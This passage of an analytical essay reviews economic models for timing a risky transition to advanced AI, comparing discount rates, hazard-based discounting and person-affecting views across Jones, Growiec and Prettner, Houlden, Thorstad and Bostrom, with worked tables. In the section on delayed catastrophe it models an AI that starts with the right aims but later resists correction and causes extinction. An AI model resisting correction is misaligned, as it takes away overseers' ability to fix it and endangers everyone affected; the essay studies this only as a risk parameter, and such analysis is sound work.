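Much of that extreme caution, though, comes from another assumption implied by the figures, that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would at the point where life is worth nothing. If η is 1.5, this puts welfare within 0.5% of its ceiling already, so no amount of growth could justify an immediate risk of more than 0.5%. The assumption also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6. Using Jones's figure while keeping ρ at 3%, η at 1.5 and growth at 30% raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

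How cautious the planner should be therefore depends on both η and how much better life could still get. Growiec and Prettner also question using η this way, because nobody knows whether people's willingness to even out their consumption over time is relevant to how humanity should treat a risk of extinction.

### When the catastrophe comes later

Discounting has a larger effect if a transition that looks successful can still end in disaster decades later. Growiec and Prettner calculate how long extinction would have to be delayed for a planner to accept an AI that is certain to cause it at a known date. With growth of 30% a year and an η of 1, the delay must be at least 267 years at a ρ of 0.2%, 42 years at 3%, and 30 years at 5%. With an η of 1.5, the minimums rise to 3,567, 196 and 118 years respectively. A higher ρ makes the planner more willing to go ahead at every value of η they consider,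 provided that the future without AI has a finite value.

They also consider an AI that starts out with the right aims but may later resist correction, causing extinction after 50 years. At an η of 1.5, the highest probability of this that the planner would accept rises from 0.08% to 3.3% as ρ rises from 0.2% to 5%. At a ρ of 5%, welfare 50 years from now counts 8% as much as welfare today, so the planner would accept a probability of extinction about 12 times as high as if the extinction were immediate.

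The timing model treats failure as an immediate catastrophe. If a failure might take decades to appear, an impatient planner would accept a higher probability of it and go ahead earlier than the model implies. The lag before the failure appears would hardly matter to a planner with no time preference if the future at stake is very long.

The same difference appears in how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. With an η of 1 and growth of 30%, the planner would give up 92% of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction in a century if ρ is 3%, but only 27% if ρ is 5%. To avoid an immediate 10% risk, the planner would give up 87% if ρ is 3% and 81% if ρ is 5%.

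If the discount rate ρ is zero, Growiec and Prettner treat a future without extinction as infinitely valuable, so any path on which extinction is certain must be worse than a permanently safe one. This conclusion requires that nothing other than AI could ever cause extinction. They acknowledge that a constant background risk of extinction would have the same effect as a higher discount rate, as long as AI didn't change that risk.

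A one-off risk is harder to judge when ρ is zero, because both choices then have infinite expected value. One can instead let ρ approach zero. With growth of 30%, the acceptable immediate risk then approaches 94% if η is 1, and zero if η is above 1. Two planners who both count later welfare fully can therefore make opposite choices if they differ on η.

### Longer lives are an exception

People can live longer as well as become richer, and the value of extra years of life isn't capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. In Jones's model with growth of 10%, cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% if η is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if η is 3.

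In Jones's examples, a more patient planner accepts more risk if success halves mortality, but less if mortality doesn't change. Jones lowers ρ minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, with an η of 2 and infinite consumption after success. The acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91% when mortality halves, and falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when it stays the same. In the timing model, the now-or-never limit also rises with patience when success makes lives longer without changing their quality.

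Part of Jones's result comes from counting additional people. He keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He gives a second example to show that the result doesn't depend on this growth. In it, the same number of people are born each year, and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number alive at any moment, so a planner who adds up welfare without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%.

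That example still has more people alive at once. If births halved when lifespans doubled, the size of the population and its total welfare each year would stay the same. The same planner would then accept no risk for the longer lives. Jones's high figures therefore depend on how the planner values longer lives and larger populations, as well as on ρ.

### Pausing before deployment

In these calculations, the planner has no reason to wait, because preparation doesn't reduce the danger. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), a post for effective altruists, extends Jones's first model so that preparation can reduce it. The post also spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs, and lets the economy grow at 2% a year when the AI is off. This ordinary growth makes the AI less valuable, and in one case the optimal length of time to run it falls from 37 years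 to 15.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause. The AI would bring growth of 30% a year and a 1% yearly risk, and the pause would lower that risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In the cases he tries, the pause raises welfare only if η is relatively low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The best result is a gain of 3.27% in the discounted value of the future, while some other cases show losses of around 0.4%.

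A low discount rate makes the pause more worthwhile because the pause postpones the growth. A planner with a higher η is more cautious but gains less from added safety, because they run the AI for much less time and so have less danger to remove. Under Jones's original rule, with growth of 30% and a yearly risk of 1%, a planner with an η of 1 would run the AI for 80 years, at a total risk of 55%. A planner with an η of 2 would run it for only five years, at a risk of about 5%. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth is therefore worth far more to the planner with an η of 1.

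If the planner can choose how long to pause, a lower discount rate can make the best pause much longer. In Houlden's examples, the yearly risk falls at a rate of 10% during the pause, from 1% to 0.6% after five years and 0.27% after 13. His original results suggested that pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either η or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, however, he reported that his code had found local optima instead of the best pauses overall, and that the corrected code shows worthwhile pauses for some parameter values. The original results are therefore weak evidence against pausing when η is high.

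There may be reason to wait even without a planned safety programme. According to Jones, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) that it can be best to delay adopting a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are partly irreversible. A planner who waits can still adopt the technology later, but may be unable to undo the harm after adopting it. Failure in the timing problem is completely irreversible, so this reason for waiting is as strong as it can be. A higher ρ weakens this reason if the gains from waiting come late.

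### Speed as a source of safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster progress without relying on a discount rate. They begin by assuming that the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the danger at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels, so faster progress reduces it by shortening the time at every level. If a dangerous stretch would last 100 years at a hazard of 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving it is 82%. Getting through it twice as fast raises that chance to 90%.

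This conclusion involves no welfare judgement, so a planner with no time preference has as much reason to accept it as an impatient one. It holds only if the danger eventually falls towards zero, fast enough to keep total risk finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Everything that affects safety must also speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technologies arrive faster, and this acceleration can make catastrophe certain.

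The timing problem therefore requires distinguishing faster preparation from less preparation. In the worked example for humanity, with a very large prize, the transition comes after 37.7 years and the chance of reaching the better state is 95%. If people did the same preparation in half the time, the chance would rise to about 97%, because they would be exposed to the background hazard for less time. If they attempted the transition after 18.9 years without preparing faster, the transition risk would be nearly 7% instead of 0.9%.

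Discounting enters in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, where a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. Under the best policy, the hazard can rise at first and then fall. While people are poor, they have better uses for the money, but as they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival is worth more.

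In this model, survival forever is possible only if η is above 1, for every positive ρ at which the planner's problem has a solution. If η is 1 or less, even a very patient planner keeps spending too much on consumption for the hazard to fall fast enough. The bounded utility that made Jones's planner refuse a gamble leads this planner to spend on safety.

The discount rate, ρ, affects the level of the hazard people face but not how fast it falls in the long run. In the main illustration, ρ is 2%, η is 1.5, growth is 2%, α is 1 and β is 2. The hazard then falls by 0.4% a year in the long run, and its level is proportional to ρ^0.8, so halving ρ would lower the hazard by about 43% at any distant date. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that making society richer affects safety policy in a similar way to making it more patient.

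In their illustration, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving all man-made dangers from today onward, and a ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. According to the abstract of a later version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers total risk, so the planner faces no trade-off.

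That argument is mainly about state risk, and moving a single risky step forward does nothing by itself to make the step safer.

### The value of the future in a model of science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, examines whether to speed up science as a whole. Faster science brings better health and higher incomes sooner, but it may also let people engineer dangerous viruses sooner. Clancy estimates that, if there were no risk to civilisation itself, the benefits would outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers added less than about 0.15% a year to mortality. The forecasts he considers best are well below that.

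Because of extinction risk, whether to speed up science depends on the value of the distant future. Clancy's forecasts come from a tournament with 170 participants, about half of them experts in relevant fields and the rest superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions. In one version of the model, speeding up science is a mistake if the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare.

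A constant stream of welfare has that value, 100 years' worth, when time preference and hazard add up to 1% a year. Judging by this threshold alone, someone who discounts at 3% would speed up science, while someone who applied only a hazard of 0.1% would value the future at 1,000 years of welfare and choose not to speed it up.

The superforecasters' estimate of yearly extinction risk, however, is about 140 times lower. If the threshold rises in proportion, the future would have to be worth roughly 14,000 years of current welfare before the answer changed, which corresponds to a discount rate of 0.007%. Planners with rates of 3% and 0.1% would then both speed up science. For them, the choice of which forecasts to trust matters more than the value of ρ.

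### Curvature and the best date

These models are mostly used to calculate acceptable risks, but we can also work out how η affects the date of a transition. In the worked example for humanity, we assume that success brings infinite consumption but leaves the hazard unchanged, and that consumption otherwise grows by 2% a year. We also assume, as in Jones's calculations, that a year of life is worth six years of consumption today.

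The threshold is the one from the timing model, except that ordinary growth now reduces the advantage of a transition as time passes:

p*(t) = (1 − u(t)/ū) × (h0 + ρ)/(h0 + ρ + r)

Here u(t) is yearly welfare without the transition and ū is the ceiling. If η is 2, the first factor is one-seventh today and shrinks by 2% a year. If η is 1, there is no ceiling, so the first factor equals 1 and the dates are the same as for a very large prize.

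| ρ | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 years | 69.3 years | 100 years |
| 1% | 15.8 years | 42.3 years | 64.7 years |
| 3% | 7.5 years | 32.0 years | 51.3 years |
| Unlimited impatience | Now | 14.7 years | 28.6 years |

A higher ρ brings the date forward in every column. The timing model's sign condition predicts this when success improves life without changing the hazard. Changing η can matter about as much. A planner with a ρ of 3% and an η of 2 waits 32 years, almost as long as one with no time preference and an η of 1. Even a planner who cares only about the present waits almost 15 years if η is 2, because no amount of wealth is worth a larger risk of immediate death.

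The result changes if success would also end the extinction hazard. With an η of 2, the best date is 37.7 years away at a ρ of zero, about 33 years at 1%, and about 28 years at 3%. Without time preference, the length of a safe future again outweighs any ceiling on its yearly welfare. With a positive ρ, the extra years count for less, and the ceiling limits how much a richer life can compensate for that.

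These long waits all depend on Jones's estimate that life today is close to as good as consumption can make it. If η is 2, even infinite consumption would improve a year of life by only one-sixth, which gives a quality ratio of about 1.17, compared with ten in the earlier examples. The lower figure comes from how people today trade money against small risks of death. It may be a poor guide to a transition that could improve health, relationships or the mind in ways that money can't currently buy.

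## Discounting only for the chance of not surviving

Hazard-based discounting reduces the weight of future welfare only for the chance that nobody survives to enjoy it, and includes no pure time preference. Stern took this position in his climate review, where he assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Ord defends it in an appendix to *The Precipice*, where he discounts welfare only by what he calls the catastrophe rate, which he expects to change over time.

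In the timing model, this position means setting ρ to zero and leaving the hazards unchanged. The best date for humanity with a very large prize is therefore still 37.7 years away, not a compromise between that and an impatient planner's date. A survival probability has the same effect on the formula as ρ, but evidence can show that it is wrong, and people can change it.

### From a constant hazard to a discount rate

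Suppose that, if humanity has survived so far, the chance of extinction in a short interval dt is h·dt. The probability of surviving until t, S(t), then falls by h·S·dt over that interval. So

dS/dt = −h·S, which gives S(t) = e^(−ht)

In 1965, the economist Menahem Yaari analysed the choices of someone who doesn't know when she will die. Let T be the unknown date of her death and u(t) her welfare at time t. Her expected lifetime welfare is the average, over all possible values of T, of the welfare she enjoys before T. Since she enjoys u(t) only if T is later than t, this average is the same as

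∫ S(t)·u(t) dt

Later welfare gets less weight in this calculation, even though nobody put a discount into it. Olivier Blanchard's 1985 model added the assumption that people die at the same rate at every age, which makes the weights fall exponentially. That assumption is unrealistic for a person, since an 80-year-old is far more likely to die this year than a 20-year-old, but it is less obviously wrong for a species.

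Stern's rate of 0.1% a year gives humanity a 90.5% chance of surviving a century and an expected future of 1,000 years. A constant rate is hard to believe over longer periods. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this rate implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. Humans have already existed for roughly 300,000 years, so a hazard this high can only come from recent dangers, which may not last.

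Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, also discounts welfare only for the chance that it won't arrive, but at 0.01% a year or less. At 0.01%, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the century, and the best date in the worked example moves from 37.7 to 59.5 years away. People with the same values can therefore differ by more than two decades on the best date because they disagree about humanity's chance of survival.

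McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, looks for the arrival date of superintelligence that minimises the total chance of an existential catastrophe, with no penalty for lateness. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing one, and that each further year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Natural dangers add only about 0.0001% a year. If these were the only other dangers, a year's delay would remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

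McAleese calls these guesses very uncertain, and the best date depends heavily on the assumption of steady progress. If the risk falls by one percentage point a year until it reaches zero, the planner should wait the full 50 years at any background hazard below 1% a year. The worked example gives an earlier date because it assumes the risk falls by a tenth each year, so each further year of waiting removes less risk than the one before.

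### Counting the same danger twice

The timing model already includes the chance that humanity won't survive until the transition. A planner who also discounts at Stern's 0.1%, because it is a respected ethical discount rate, counts that chance twice. The table shows the effect for a very large prize, a background hazard of 0.1% and a starting risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | How often the planner counts the hazard | Risk threshold | Best date | Chance of reaching the better state |
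|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Once | 0.94% | 37.7 years | 95.4% |
| 10% | Twice | 1.86% | 31.2 years | 95.1% |
| 1% | Once | 9.0% | 170 years | 76.7% |
| 1% | Twice | 16.6% | 110 years | 74.7% |

The error nearly doubles the acceptable risk. When safety improves quickly, it lowers humanity's chance of success by only about a quarter of a percentage point, because dates close to the best one are almost as good. When safety improves slowly, it lowers that chance by two percentage points and brings the transition forward by 60 years.

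Discounting only for the chance of not surviving can also make people start the transition too late. Existing people who expect it to give them longer lives of the same quality should wait 9.4 years if they have no time preference. If they add their 2.5% death rate as a discount rate, they will wait 11 years, because discounting delays a transition whose benefits are mostly extra years of life.

The British formula makes the mistake easier to avoid. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives it as r = δ + L + μg, where r is the overall discount rate (not the speed of safety progress), δ is pure time preference, L is an allowance for catastrophic risk and μg is the growth term. Because L is separate, an analyst whose model already includes the relevant dangers can leave it out. Copying the official 1% for L into the timing model as ρ would move the best date from 37.7 years to 15.8. That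 1% is also too high for an extinction risk, since it would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving the century. It makes more sense as an allowance for lesser disasters that would wipe out the benefits of a particular project.

A planner may still include some hazards in a discount rate. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, allows this on two conditions. The event must come from outside the model, and the value of what follows it must be the same whichever policy the planner chose. Most of the background hazard fails the second condition. For example, an asteroid in 2100 might destroy a humanity that had not made the transition but be harmless to one that had made it in 2070.

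The hazard that would remain after success, h1, can meet both conditions. If h0 is 0.1% and h1 is 0.02%, the planner can use a discount rate of 0.02% and a background hazard of 0.08% that ends with success. The model then gives exactly the same dates, because she has only moved the 0.02% from the hazard to the discount rate.

### When success changes the hazard

Treating a hazard as a fixed discount rate can hide the main benefit of a transition, which may be that it lowers the hazard.

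A transition might make humanity safer without improving life in any other way. If it cuts the yearly extinction risk from 0.1% to one in 100,000, the expected future grows from 1,000 years to 100,000, and the best date is 37.8 years away. A planner who kept discounting at 0.1% after success would value both futures at 1,000 years, and would conclude that the transition achieved nothing and should never happen.

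The best date also depends on how low the hazard falls after the transition. In the next table, the hazard before the transition stays at 0.1%, there is no time preference, and the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The now-or-never limit is the highest risk worth taking if the planner can't wait.

| Yearly hazard after success | Now-or-never limit, equal quality | Best date, equal quality | Now-or-never limit, twice the quality | Best date, twice the quality |
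|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37.7 years | 100% | 37.7 years |
| 0.01% | 90% | 38.7 years | 95% | 38.2 years |
| 0.05% | 50% | 44.3 years | 75% | 40.4 years |
| 0.09% | 10% | 59.6 years | 55% | 43.4 years |
| 0.1% | 0 | Never | 50% | 44.3 years |

As the hazard after the transition rises towards the hazard before it, the transition brings less benefit and the case for making it early weakens. The now-or-never limit falls linearly, while the best date moves slowly until most of the hazard remains. The date is more sensitive to the remaining hazard when safety progress is slower. If the transition risk falls by 1% a year, the best date at equal quality is 170 years away when the transition ends the hazard and 239 years away when it halves the hazard.

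### Thorstad on persistent risk

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad questions how much reducing existential risk is worth if the danger persists. He starts with a model in which every century has the same value and the same chance of ending in extinction. The expected future is worth four centuries of life if that chance is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

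If people cut this century's risk x by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged, their chance of surviving the century rises by f·x. Surviving it is worth 1/x centuries, counting the current one, so the gain is f centuries whatever x is. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, about 5 years if it starts at 20% and about 50 years if it starts at 2%. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every century is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%.

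The value can be much larger only if what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis is true, meaning that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century from then on, cutting the current century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably still not survive to the end of that period.

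Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Greater wisdom or international unity might help, but he thinks neither would reduce the risk by the orders of magnitude required. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids more than from engineered diseases or hostile AI. He also criticises a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, partly because danger in that model comes from consumption, not technology. Aschenbrenner's later work with Trammell makes danger depend on the level of technology, so that objection has less force against it.

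In the timing problem, the perils would end in a different way, through a successful transition. Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could do this, because it raises too many separate questions. His paper shows how much depends on whether h1 is high after a transition, but it does not show that h1 will be high. Someone who justifies a risky transition by the length of the future needs evidence that success would keep people safe for a very long time, including from dangers the new technology creates.

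Raising the hazard after the transition (h1) delays the best date if the hazard before it (h0) stays fixed, but raising both together can bring it forward. Suppose the transition doubles the quality of life and leaves the hazard unchanged. The best date is 44.3 years away if the hazard is 0.1% a year, but 36.8 years away if it is 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year. If humanity probably has less time left either way, it has more reason to reach the better years soon.

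### When nobody knows the hazard

A known constant hazard and an unknown one give very different long-run chances of survival. Suppose Stern's 0.1% and Ng's 0.01% are equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving until time t is then the average of the two survival probabilities, and the effective discount rate is the yearly rate at which that average falls.

| Years from now | Chance of surviving until then | Effective yearly rate at that time |
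|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.055% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | 63.6% | 0.036% |
| 5,000 | 30.7% | 0.011% |
| 10,000 | 18.4% | 0.010% |

The discount rate starts at the average of the two hazards and falls towards the lower one. Surviving for 5,000 years would be strong evidence that the hazard was 0.01% all along, so the discount rate would by then be close to 0.01%. Applying the average rate of 0.055% throughout would put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at 0.4%, when it is more than 18%.

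Martin Weitzman made this argument about uncertain interest rates in 1998, and Peter Sozou made it about uncertain hazards the same year. Sozou showed that if the unknown hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving until t is 1/(1 + kt). With a mean of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 91% chance of surviving a century, almost the same as Stern's figure, but a 1 in 11 chance of surviving 10,000 years. Ord concludes that people should discount the very long run as if they lived in the safest world they find plausible.

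Weitzman's version for interest rates was controversial because Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present values reverses the result. Survival probabilities avoid this puzzle because the overall chance of being alive in a given year is the average of the chances under each possible hazard rate.

Falling rates of this kind don't make plans unstable, either. Survivors revise their beliefs about the hazard as the original planner expected, so the passage of time alone gives them no reason to depart from her plan. A kinship discount that declines with time, by contrast, gives later planners a reason to change the date.

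Uncertainty about the hazard before the transition changes the best date only modestly. If Stern's and Ng's figures are equally likely, the best date for a very large prize is 43.5 years away, compared with 43.3 years for a known hazard of 0.055%. The difference is small because the effective rate hardly falls in so short a time.

Uncertainty about the hazard after success can matter much more. Suppose a transition would not change the quality of life and would probably leave the yearly hazard at 0.1%, but has a 5% chance of cutting it to one in a million. The expected future after success is then about 51,000 years, of which 50,000 come from the 5% chance of the lower hazard. The best date is 37.9 years away. A planner who used the average hazard of 0.095% would value that future at about 1,050 years and wait 66 years.

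*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar reply to Thorstad. It treats the danger from superintelligence as a step risk, and adds that the danger never existed if superintelligence turns out to be impossible. The post's subjective estimate is a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. One reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5%. But even a 0.5% chance of a million safe years is worth 5,000 expected years, five times the entire future at Stern's constant rate. Thorstad's strongest conclusions therefore require near-certainty that no lasting safety will come, not just doubts about the arguments for it.

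### Does a greater danger weaken the case for prevention?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that a greater threat of extinction gives people less incentive to prevent it. They build on Blanchard's model, with a constant death rate m for each individual and a constant extinction risk M for everyone. They include no other reason for discounting.

A selfish individual loses her future if she dies or if humanity goes extinct, so each year she multiplies the weight on welfare by (1 − m)(1 − M), where m is her death rate and M is the extinction risk. If the death rate is 2.5% and the extinction risk is 0.1%, her discount rate is about 2.6%. Someone who cares about a whole dynasty of constant size multiplies by 1 − M alone, which gives a rate of 0.1%. A new member replaces each one who dies, so the dynasty's total welfare continues unless everyone dies together. A planner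 who adds up the welfare of a population of constant size also discounts at 0.1% in the long run.

A "selfish gene" perspective falls between these cases. From this perspective, a child replaces only about half of a parent's genome, so births make up for only part of the loss from deaths, even in a population of constant size.

Extinction risk therefore always adds to the discount rate, whereas reproduction can offset the effect of ordinary mortality. If people came to believe the extinction risk was 1% instead of 0.1%, the selfish individual's rate would rise from about 2.6% to 3.5%, and the dynasty's would rise tenfold. Growiec and Prettner infer that people who acknowledge the danger become more impatient and so invest less in reducing it, which makes extinction even more likely.

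The first step is right. An investment that only raises consumption in a hundred years is worth much less if humanity has a 37% chance of surviving until then than if it has a 90% chance. But preventing extinction also raises the chance of survival. The model calculates discount rates and doesn't include the option of prevention, so the second step needs a separate test. The table shows the expected number of years humanity would gain from four kinds of prevention, assuming constant quality of life and no time preference.

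| Action | Gain at a hazard of 0.1% a year | Gain at a hazard of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the danger for one year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Cut the danger by 0.05 percentage points for one year | 0.5 years | 0.05 years |
| Halve the danger permanently | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Replace the danger with a million safe years | 999,000 years | 999,900 years |

The paradox appears in the second and third rows, where people remove part of the danger and the rest still threatens what they have saved. It disappears in the first row, and in the last row the greater danger slightly increases the gain. Growiec and Prettner allow for an exception if people believe that an intervention will lower the extinction risk, but it is odd to call this an exception because that belief is the normal reason for investing in prevention. How the incentive changes depends on what the intervention does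 to the remaining danger.

The argument works best when there are several dangers and people can affect only one. Permanently removing a hazard of 0.1% a year adds about 9,100 years to humanity's expected future if the other dangers add up to 0.01% a year, but only about nine years if they add up to 1%. People therefore have less reason to remove one danger if they expect another to end humanity soon.

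If a transition would end the background danger, it becomes more urgent as that danger grows. With a very large prize, raising the background hazard from 0.1% to 1% brings the best date forward from 37.7 to 16.6 years and raises the acceptable transition risk from 0.94% to 8.7%. Growiec and Prettner are right in this respect, because fear of other catastrophes gives people a reason to spend less time making the transition itself safe.

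### Unpredictability as a reason to discount a little more

Some people who reject pure time preference still want a small extra discount rate on practical grounds. They argue that forecasts become less reliable further into the future, so people should not postpone clear benefits for speculative ones. For example, it would seem absurd to delay a very beneficial technology by five years to lower the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points.

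Background hazard is usually enough to rule out that delay. At 0.1% a year, waiting five years lowers the chance of survival by about half a percentage point, 500 times as much as the delay raises it. The delay would be worthwhile only if there were almost no other danger. If the only other hazards were natural ones of one in a million a year, the delay would add twice as much safety as it removed.

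A planner should also account for doubts about the forecasts in the part of the model they concern. If she suspects that further preparation won't make the transition any safer, she should lower her estimate of the benefit of waiting rather than raise her discount rate. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that preparation achieves nothing, and expects never to find out which case she is in. With a very large prize and the usual 10% progress in the other cases, her best date moves from 37.7 years to 36.6. An extra discount rate of 0.1%, which sounds just as modest, would move it to 31.2.

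Uncertainty about how good the future will be does not always lower its expected value. If life after success is equally likely to be twice as good as expected or worth nothing, its expected value is unchanged. Discounting for this uncertainty every year would lower the value of a late success more than that of an early one, even though both are equally hard to predict.

Unpredictability justifies a discount rate when each year brings some chance of an event that would make the choice irrelevant. Mintz-Woo has this kind of case in mind, and he includes more than extinction. If a planner put the probability of such unforeseen events at 0.01% a year, before and after the transition, her best date would come about eleven months earlier. To justify a much higher rate, she would need reason to think such events were common. Surprises can also favour waiting, for instance if someone discovers a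 safer way to reach the same benefits.

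## Counting only people who already exist

Someone who gives every future year full weight can still want an early transition if they count only the years lived by people now alive. Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence is the fullest account of what this person-affecting view implies. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, which he says he may never do.

### Forty years against 1,400

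Bostrom gets his 40 remaining years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. His 1,400 years is the life expectancy of someone who permanently kept the death rate of a healthy 20- to 25-year-old in a rich country, about 0.05% to 0.08% a year. He assumes a successful superintelligence would develop medicine good enough to give everyone that death rate.

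These figures give the now-or-never limit of about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than 40. Bostrom warns that calling this an acceptable risk could be "highly misleading", although the headings of two of his tables use the word "acceptable". The calculation shows only which choice gives more years on average.

A footnote in the paper allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of people who would die. A reader of the version on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes match. The reader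 added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the original gamble worse than the massacre, because the survivors of the massacre could rebuild.

Other readers called the 1,400 years arbitrary and suggested a million or a billion. Either number would hardly change the best date. In the worked example, where the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, existing people with no time preference should wait 9.4 years if success would give them 1,400 years of life, and 9.1 years if their lives would never end. A much smaller gain would delay the best date. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the best date would be 19.5 years away, and the now-or-never limit would be 33%.

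### Best dates with and without a better life

The table gives the best wait for existing people at four rates of time preference. The figures come from Bostrom's tables, except those for doubled quality when ρ is zero, which follow from his formula.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Quality of life after success | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | Same | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
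| 20% | 10% | Doubled | 6 months | Now | Now | Now |
| 50% | 10% | Same | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 10% | Doubled | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | Same | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 50% | 50% | Doubled | 3.9 years | 3.5 years | 3.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 80% | 1% | Same | 14.3 years | 49.7 years | 75.8 years | 102.5 years |
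| 80% | 1% | Doubled | 12.9 years | 21.9 years | 27.1 years | 31.4 years |

As Bostrom found, discounting delays the launch when success only lengthens life, but brings it forward when success also improves the quality of life enough. In the last row, doubling the quality of life is not enough to bring the launch forward, but a tenfold improvement would cut the wait at a ρ of 3% from 27.1 years to less than three months.

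Some of the longest waits in the paper amount to never launching. With a starting risk of 80%, progress of 0.1% a year, equal quality and a ρ of 3%, the formula recommends waiting 612 years. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, someone alive today has about one chance in four million of living that long. (The tables also contain a misprint, which a reader found by recalculating them. With no time preference, a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not 14.3.)

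### Death as the cost of waiting

Leaving out future people usually brings the best date forward even when ρ is zero, because the main loss from waiting is then individual deaths rather than extinction. In the worked example, the yearly loss rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

Going ahead after 9.4 years is therefore best for existing people, while waiting 37.7 years is best for humanity if success would end the risk of extinction. The chance of reaching the better state differs greatly between the two dates.

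| | After 9.4 years | After 37.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Transition risk | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Chance that humanity reaches the better state | 81% | 95% |
| Chance that an average person alive today reaches it | 64% | 39% |

The later date gives humanity 14 more chances in 100 but takes 25 from the average living person.

The person-affecting view doesn't always favour haste. A large geoengineering scheme, for example, might end the risk of extinction without curing diseases or otherwise improving life. It would lower the yearly death rate of people alive now only from 2.5% to 2.4%. If the choice were now or never, they should refuse a risk above 4%. If they could wait and safety improved by 10% a year, they should wait 39.6 years, slightly longer than humanity should. If safety improved by only 1% a year, they should wait 285 years, by which time they would all be dead, whereas humanity should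 wait 170. With 10% progress, excluding future people brings the date forward only if success would add more than about two years to the average person's remaining life.

The case for haste also weakens if people can live longer without the transition. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, raising remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait in the worked example would grow from 9.4 to 15.3 years.

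Bostrom finds the same effect in a more detailed scenario. A system is ready today, but deploying it now would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years, and 2% after that. With a ρ of 3%, the best pause is 6.3 years. It is 18 years if the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 at the outset, and about 34 years if ρ is also halved. If the death rate doubles instead, the best pause is 2.6 years.

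One reader objected that the paper never estimates how likely such medical advances are, even though they could greatly change the answer. Others made a similar point about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, because any real chance of revival would make dying during the wait less of a loss. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify waiting longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that few people choose cryonics.

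### Is 2.5% a year the right death rate?

The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that period. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model's annual death rate is more than three times as high.

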